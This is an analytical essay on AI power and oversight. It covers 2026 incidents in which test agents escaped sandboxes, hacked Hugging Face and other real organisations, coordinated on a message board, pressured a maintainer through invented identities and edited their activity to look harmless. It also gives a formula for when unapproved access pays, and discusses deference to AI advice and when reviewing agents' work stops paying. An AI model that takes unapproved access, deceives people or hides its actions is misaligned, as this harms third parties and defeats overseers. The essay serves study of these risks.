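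The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built a well-known argument about AI risk on this idea. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the argument is conditional. It concerns highly capable systems that act as agents, whose objectives could conflict with human interests and whose strategies could favour more control over their surroundings. It doesn't require the systems to be hostile or imply that every capable AI will seek power.

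Suppose an agent's only aim is to finish its task. Let *p* be its chance of finishing with the access it has, *r* its chance with extra, unapproved access, and *d* the chance that someone notices and stops it. The agent does better by taking the access when *r* × (1 − *d*) is greater than *p*, or equivalently when *d* is less than 1 − *p*/*r*. If the extra access would raise its chances from 60% to 90%, a one-in-three risk of being stopped cancels the advantage. If the task is impossible within the rules, *p* is zero, and the agent does better by taking the access unless it is certain to be stopped. An agent that has learned to respect limits would stay within them whatever the odds.

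The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as Uuk and colleagues describe it, uses the term *active* loss of control for AI systems that get around or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or face competition, and the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. An agent taking access that nobody approved could be an early step towards active loss of control.

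### What experiments had shown

In their review, published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers separately rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of it, and would give similar results outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

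A review of 19 studies concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength and direction of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but the models may have been matching patterns in artificial prompts. Two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. None of the studies scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

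The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models behind the incidents of 2026. It also leaves out passive and delegated loss of control, so it can't help settle whether people will voluntarily hand over too much control. Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence. That probably favoured striking results, so it doesn't explain the review's modest verdict. They doubt that responsible researchers can ever get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, since nobody should test a dangerous agent on real systems. In 2026, several organisations accidentally did something close to this.

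### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software inside the test and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, but it had not given the agents direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). They could only install software packages through an internal service.

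The agents found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR's investigators counted roughly 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 on the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

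OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop this. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to the agents, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. After the agents' traffic crashed the package service on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

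Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. It locked away the research model that had driven the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs.

Some of the agents' behaviour fits instrumental convergence closely. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One agent wrote in its notes that its work had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

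The access didn't help the agents, most of which already had the right answer. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. A theory about what is useful to a goal may predict what a system does even when the system is wrong about its situation and its actions achieve nothing.

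Task difficulty also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The calculation above would predict this for an agent with almost no chance of succeeding honestly.

The agents' skill enabled them to break out, but their inclination to do so came at least partly from behaviour that OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded in training. During one of the runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools, and OpenAI found that the training then reinforced this.

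### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were asked to find a secret hidden on another machine. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

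In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional target had the same name as an active website. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.

Mythos 5, a newer model, published harmful software on a public site, where 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. To publish the software, the model needed an account, which required an email address. It first thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to raise money for one, though nobody had mentioned money in the task. It failed, then found a way to do without the number. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, because the model sought money only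 to help with its next step.

The third model, an unreleased research system, broke into one company's application. It then concluded from the evidence that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review found the first signs of the incidents. It regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to believe the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. That is fair for much of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

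### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and arranged for the developers' hacking filters to be off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, each trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

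In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several identities and using them to press the volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Other agents later found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real harm, and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. None of the agents broke out of AISI's test environment.

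Some agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its scope, but others behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't yet tell when the agents had evidence that they were dealing with real people, or how far they treated the exchanges as fiction.

### A research task in Australia

In June, an AI agent that OpenAI had set to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. In the portal, it retrieved non-public data, read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or kept any access.

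OpenAI's security staff had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September they emailed the Australian agency at an inbox for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon. The portal was one of at least four Australian government sites known by September to have had such intrusions, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

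Companies could choose whether to report such a breach. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Australia would make reporting mandatory and set up a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review behind his announcement set no start date and only asked officials to consider reporting rules, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

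### Careless people or capable agents?

Human carelessness explains much of this. AISI chose to leave the internet open, Anthropic and Irregular failed to check that it was closed, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a warning. All three asked their models to attack something and turned off the filters that would have restrained them. On this account, delegation still explains the incidents, because people gave the models a network connection and permission to hack, then didn't watch what happened. This account fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that known control techniques would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

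If carelessness is the main cause, better models needn't bring more incidents. Incidents should fall as organisations isolate their tests and monitor them properly, and should stay rare among ordinary customers, whose models run with filters on. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

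This explanation is weakest for OpenAI's agents. The company had let the ExploitGym agents install software packages, and they used that permission to get internet access and take control of another company's server. A weaker model with the same permission would only have installed packages. The agent in the Australian case wasn't taking a hacking test. Nobody at OpenAI chose to give the agents the reach they obtained in either case, and Hugging Face and the Australian government hadn't delegated anything to them.

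If growing capability is the main cause, the same permissions will give each better model more reach, and precautions that were once adequate will stop being so. A company would then have to tighten its agents' access to keep their power from growing. Precautions have already become outdated this way at AISI, which judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

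AISI's figures allow a rough comparison, since all seven models had internet access and no hacking filters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. Permissions alone therefore didn't determine what happened, but the sample is small, and the difference between models could come from inclination as much as from ability. Of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, only the newest, a research model, stopped when it found that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

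So if delegation means access that someone knowingly granted, AI power does not come only from delegation. People chose where the agents started by giving them computers, tools and tasks, but the agents' abilities and training affected how far they got. This does not establish that power follows from capability regardless of what people do, since none of the incidents shows agents getting past a competent organisation that had put the known precautions in place.

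### How long the reach lasted

On 8 July, OpenAI rebuilt its package service, cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened access. The agents got back onto the internet the same day and set up a new message board. This was the closest thing to a test of known precautions, though not a fair one, because the people who repaired the service didn't know about everything they needed to block. Still, it shows that a partial fix may hold for only a few hours.

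People were able to end these incidents once they understood what was happening. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stopped their test runs, and OpenAI disabled its research model. According to Uuk and colleagues, *The Loss of Control Playbook* grades incidents by their severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the consequences, and reserves the term "strict" loss of control for cases that score high on both. These incidents score low on the second measure, which is important evidence against the more alarming interpretation, because an agent that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that goes out of bounds until someone notices.

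But people were often slow to notice. Anthropic found its earliest cases about three months after they happened, and OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare intrusion and 83 days to report it. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had let it tell the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another unauthorised access, according to Infobae, though the monitoring had not prevented an agent from getting in.

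## Can an AI that only advises hold power?

An AI model that only answers questions in a company's chat window has no login to misuse and does nothing until somebody types a question. But a clerk might still pay a doubtful invoice because the model told her it was genuine. She could ignore the model, so whether it has any power over the payment depends on how people treat advice from a machine.

### How advice settles an outcome

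An adviser can decide a great deal by choosing the options. Suppose the finance director asks the model to find a packaging supplier, and it suggests three of the forty firms that would do. She picks one of the three herself, but the model has already excluded the other thirty-seven. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps all the formal authority but loses some of the real authority. Park counts sorting and summarising among the main reasons companies want such systems, and both shift real authority in the same way. For example, a manager who reads only the complaints that software has marked urgent has left the decision about the rest to the software.

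An AI that only advises can also influence decisions by setting the default. If the model drafts a reply that accepts a supplier's price rise, a clerk can send it with one click but has to write a new email to refuse. In a 2003 experiment on organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that, without any attempt at persuasion, 82% of participants agreed to be donors when they had to opt out, compared with 42% when they had to opt in.

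People also have to justify going against advice in a way that they don't have to justify following it. If the clerk pays a false invoice that the model called genuine, she can blame the model. But if she withholds payment on a genuine invoice against the model's advice and the supplier stops delivering, she has to explain why she thought she knew better.

### Judges and risk scores

Some of the best evidence on this comes from American courts, where judges have used simple prediction tools for decades. In 2011, Kentucky officials scored defendants using twelve questions about matters such as past convictions and missed court dates. They then told the judge whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial. In June of that year, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring bail money. The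 scoring stayed the same, and judges could still decide otherwise.

This let the economist Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. She compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. She also estimated how many judges had ignored the risk levels until the law made them look, and adjusted for it. The recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line.

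Albright's explanation is that the recommendation took some of the blame off the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have behaved. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 1 to jailing a harmless person and a weight of 4 to the blame she would get for a release that goes wrong. She will release a defendant only if the chance *m* of trouble satisfies 4*m* < 1 − *m*, or *m* below 20%. If an official recommendation halves the blame, the condition becomes 2*m* < 1 − *m* and the threshold rises to 33%, so she releases more people without learning anything new about them.

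Albright's results fit this account but don't prove it, since some judges may have wanted to do what the legislature asked. Judges also had plenty of room to refuse. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that just before the law, judges had released 32% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright estimates that the whole policy raised this rate by about half, which would bring it to 48%, so judges were still rejecting the recommendation about as often as they followed it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2018) looked at how many defendants got out of jail, including those who paid. If judges had always followed the tool, releases in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points. They rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

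Virginia's judges behaved similarly when the state introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just either side of the cutoff for recommending a sentence other than jail or prison. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all the offenders the tool recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

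Judges had a reason for many of these refusals. The tool rated young offenders as high risk because youth predicts reoffending, while courts have long treated youth as grounds for mercy. The final version of the study, which Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024, found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In their simulations, strictly following the tool would have put fewer people in prison but given young offenders longer sentences. The judges still decided how much punishment a person deserved, which the tool was not built to assess.

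### Too little trust and too much

These tools were checklists that long predate today's AI. Studies of slightly newer systems also found people ignoring good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions and the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions didn't. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treated them as independent evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray.

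Psychologists have found in experiments that people sometimes avoid algorithms' advice and sometimes prefer it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person, because they lost confidence in it faster after a mistake. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people numerical advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or a person. People relied on the advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters relied on it less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

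The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail. If that is the main difference, people will defer most to systems whose mistakes they rarely discover. At the end of the month, people learn whether a sales forecast was wrong, but they may never learn that a language model explained a contract wrongly, and its wrong explanations are as fluent as its right ones.

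*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone. When the AI alone outperformed the human alone, adding the human tended to worsen the result. Evidently, people can't be relied on to tell good advice from bad in each case. Few of these experiments used language models like those people consult now.

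### What happens with chatbots

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, distinguishes the two by whether the output supports the user's judgement or replaces it. Surrender is broader than *automation bias*, the older term for the errors people make when they act on a wrong alert or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

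Their experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much or as little as they liked. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

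| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many of those people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer on their own. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure because it shows how many people missed a right answer they would otherwise have found.

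Access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still helped on average. People scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% when they worked alone. On these figures, access helps as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time, and real chatbots do far better than that on puzzles like these. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational" when the system is statistically better than the person.

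More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and those who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. They had deferred to it without noticing its mistakes. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced this deference but didn't remove it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

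Another 2026 experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, suggests that advice also discourages people from admitting ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy earns a reward. This matters in an office because a clerk who doesn't know whether an invoice is genuine will probably ask someone, but not if a chatbot has already given her a confident answer.

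Laboratory puzzles have little at stake, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million real conversations that consumers had with its Claude models over a week in December 2025. It looked for signs of *disempowerment*, such as a conversation that could leave the user with a distorted picture of reality. Severe cases of that kind were rare, at roughly one conversation in 1,300. The study estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

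Software development made up about 40% of use and carried very little of this risk, which was concentrated in less common subjects. So the people most likely to lose their own judgement are probably not employees using AI for work. The study mainly rated the potential for harm, and cases where harm seemed to have happened were less common. An AI company was also judging its own product, using transcripts that rarely show what a person did next. Still, no comparable evidence exists for real users, and even a rate of one in 1,300 adds up to a lot of people when so many use the same model.

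### When a score is itself a decision

Whether advice amounts to a decision is already a legal question. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could apparently avoid the rule by having software produce a score and a person sign the decision letter.

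The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what it held on her. It told her her score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them, calling that a trade secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions about contracts.

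The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank could truthfully say it didn't know how the score worked. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract requires it, national or EU law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

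The ruling depends on what lenders do with the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding. If bank staff had overruled low scores as often as Kentucky's judges overruled the recommendations they received, the same SCHUFA score from the same software would probably have counted only as advice.

Measuring how closely outcomes follow the advice is a better test of power than asking who signed. But it is incomplete, because a bank that follows a score might have refused the same people after reading their files itself. The score would then match the decisions without changing them. To find out, someone would have to change the scores and see whether the loans changed too. Albright's study did something like this, since the recommendations changed while the risk scores stayed the same.

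The legal rule protects only people, and only from decisions with serious effects, so it doesn't cover the director's packaging suppliers. A clerk who asks a chatbot a question also leaves a much smaller record than a bank that buys thousands of scores, so it is hard to show that her employer "draws strongly" on the chatbot's answers.

### Is the advice better than a person's?

Deference would spread faster if AI were plainly better than people at judging the future or changing minds. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and that skilled people are already close to the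 limit.

Forecasters are usually compared by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, and the best language model scored 0.101. A straight-line projection put the models level with superforecasters around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of December 2025 to January 2028.

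If AI caught up with the best human forecasters, that wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't pull clearly ahead. Their prediction was also about geopolitics, while many ForecastBench questions are about data series such as share prices. A lasting AI lead over good human teams on political questions would count against their prediction. Still, a government department can't hire a team of superforecasters for every question that comes up, but it can ask a model all those questions. So officials might come to rely on AI forecasts even if they are no better than the best human ones.

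The evidence on persuasion is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier experiment, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. That objection still applies, since a donor may be glad to have given the money, so a donation isn't clearly against her own interest.

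Their literal prediction therefore survives, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. If professionals were already near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, AI shouldn't have beaten them by so much. Narayanan and Kapoor did allow that people have minor limitations, such as running out of patience, and said it was unclear how much to discount for them. But a charity or a fraudster choosing between people and AI wouldn't discount for them at all.

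A direct test would have to get people to do something they would regret, such as handing over their savings, and no ethics committee should approve it. Researchers could at least ask donors a month later whether they wish they had kept the money.

### Whose power is it?

Relying on a better-informed adviser doesn't have to reduce anyone's power. A driver who follows a navigation app through an unfamiliar city gets where she wants to go, soon notices if it sends her the wrong way, and can buy a map instead. Reliance is reasonable when the user has some evidence that the adviser is good at this sort of question, finds out when it is wrong, and can stop using it without serious hardship. The clerk's trust in the chat window doesn't meet the second condition, because a false invoice may go unnoticed for months. In the SCHUFA case, the bank relied on the adviser, but the loan applicant, who had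 not, bore the result.

People who defer to advice give power to whoever can change their actions by changing that advice. Kentucky's legislature gained this power by attaching a recommendation to the risk levels. Lawmakers couldn't decide a single bail case, but the recommendation led judges to decide many of them differently. Judges lost some real authority to lawmakers through the tool. In the credit case, the power lay with SCHUFA, which chose the factors and kept them secret, though each bank could in principle have stopped buying the scores.

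With a commercial language model, the developer is in that position. Park models this as a limit on how far a customer can move a model away from its default recommendation. If the model favours one option 90% of the time, getting it to favour the other takes a shift of 0.51 on Park's measure. At 99%, the shift needed is 1.61, and the customer's instructions may not be enough. A manager who signs whatever the model recommends is responsible for a preference that the developer trained into it. The developer may not have intended that preference or even know about it, in which case it has power it isn't using.

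Sometimes nobody has the power. The model that called the false invoice genuine made a mistake. Only the fraudster wanted the payment, and he had no influence over the model unless he had planted an instruction in the invoice. If thousands of clerks asked the same model about similar invoices, they would make the same mistake, which could do more damage than one bad employee. Nobody would be directing the model's influence, which fits Chin and colleagues' idea that people can lose control without a machine gaining any.

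Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would give a different answer, because they treat advanced AI systems as holders of power in their own right. Loan applicants do experience the score as a power over them, but treating the scoring system as the holder makes it easy to overlook the company that can rewrite it. An adviser would hold power of its own if it steered people towards an outcome that neither its developer nor its user had chosen, and kept adjusting its advice until they got there. The agent in AISI's test attempted this when it invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting its code, but he refused.

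The usual safeguards against delegation don't work very well in any of these cases. The director can cancel the banking copy's password in a minute, but the clerk will still be in the habit of believing what she reads in the chat window. She would need another way to check an invoice, such as a supplier's phone number that didn't come from the invoice, and an employer who doesn't ask her to explain every payment she delays.

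## When does it pay to stop checking an AI's work?

The clerk could phone the supplier about every invoice that the model classifies as genuine. But each call takes time, and if almost every invoice is genuine, her employer will soon ask whether the calls are worth the time. Any company whose staff review an AI's work faces this question, and the answer affects how much real authority the AI has, even if nobody changes its permissions.

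### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the small company has an AI agent that writes changes to the software behind its online shop. An employee can review each change before it goes live, at a cost of $15 in working time. He catches 80% of the faulty changes, and each one that gets through costs $500 on average in lost orders and repairs. Reviewing pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of a review

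With these numbers, the left side is the error rate times $400, so reviewing pays if the agent gets more than 3.75% of its changes wrong.

Factories have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. In 1986, the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed inspecting every incoming part if the share of bad parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise inspecting none (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, the rule assumes that a later test will catch any bad part before the product leaves the factory. A faulty change to the shop may not be tested later, so it can reach customers.

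The table shows the cost per change at different error rates.

| Agent's error rate | Cost with review | Cost without review | Loss from uncaught errors if the company picks the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 + $5 = $20 | $25 | $5 |
| 3.75% | $15 + $3.75 = $18.75 | $18.75 | either $3.75 or $18.75 |
| 2% | $15 + $2 = $17 | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $15 + $1 = $16 | $5 | $5 |

When the company replaces an agent that has a 5% error rate with one that has a 2% error rate, it stops reviewing changes, and its total cost per change falls from $20 to $10. But the loss from uncaught errors doubles from $5 to $10 per change, because nobody is checking the better agent's work. That loss would fall below $5 only if the better agent's error rate fell below 1%.

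The company is still better off, since it saves $15 of working time and loses only $5 more to errors. The threshold rises if somebody else bears part of the loss. Suppose half the harm from a faulty change falls on customers, whose addresses leak, and the company doesn't compensate them. The company then loses only $250 per error, and the threshold doubles to 7.5%. If the agent makes errors in 5% of changes, skipping the review saves the company $5 per change but leaves the company and its customers together $5 worse off. Making the company compensate its customers would bring the threshold back to 3.75%.

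The loss per error is also hard to estimate, because one rare disaster can dominate the average. Suppose that out of 1,000 faulty changes, 999 cost $100 each and one wipes the order database, which costs $400,100. The average loss is $500. But a company that has seen only the ordinary faults will estimate it at $100 and conclude that reviewing pays only if the error rate is above 18.75%.

### Capability without reliability

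A 3.75% error rate means success on 96.25% of tasks, a much higher standard than the usual measures of AI progress use. METR's best-known time horizons assume a 50% success rate, but it also estimates them for 80%. In February 2026, it put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the 50% horizon was about four minutes and the 80% horizon 37 seconds. Both horizons have grown greatly, but the tasks an agent can do reliably are still much shorter than those it can do only some of the time.

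The February figure for Opus 4.6 is probably a little high. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. If that curve held up to the 96.25% standard, Opus 4.6 would meet it only on tasks that take a person two or three minutes. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that the company should keep reviewing an agent's longer tasks for now, at least where an error costs hundreds of dollars.

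One reason for the gap is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on one step in a thousand, it will finish a 700-step task about half the time. To finish it 99% of the time, it would have to make such mistakes about 70 times less often. If these mistakes were the only cause, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was about a fourteenth. Agents also fail because some tasks of a given length are too hard for them. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

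Predictable failures take much less work to guard against. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same six out of ten kinds of task, while the other solves every kind 60% of the time. The company can give the first agent the six kinds it can do and keep the others for its staff, but it has to check everything the second agent does.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research questions and on simulated customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0.04 if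 the agent solves it in three of five runs.

Consistency was low in every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, moderately in customer service and barely on the research questions. Models got better at estimating how often they were right. But on the research questions, they didn't get noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse at it. The company therefore can't safely ask an agent which of its changes need review.

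Narayanan was also on the team, and the result suits his and Kapoor's wider view that AI will spread slowly. The result covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agent on each. The scores deliberately leave out how often an agent succeeds overall, so they can stay flat while agents fail less often, as they have since 2024. For some tasks, that drop in failures alone is a good reason to review less. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was never wrong would be perfectly reliable, but say current models are far from that on realistic tasks. They think an agent that unpredictably fails one time in ten can be a useful assistant but shouldn't work unsupervised.

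### Reviewers run out of time

Agents produce work much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before merging it. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached the target and was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

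Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

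The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had found few problems. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has traced yet and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied a favourable case, a company that didn't limit its spending on AI tools.

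A heavier workload changes two numbers in the rule. Suppose the reviewer at the small company has twice as much to do, so his time is worth twice as much, and he now catches only 40% of errors because he is rushing. The threshold rises from 3.75% to 15%. The company then has a reason to stop reviewing the agent's work because there is so much of it, even though the agent is no more reliable than before.

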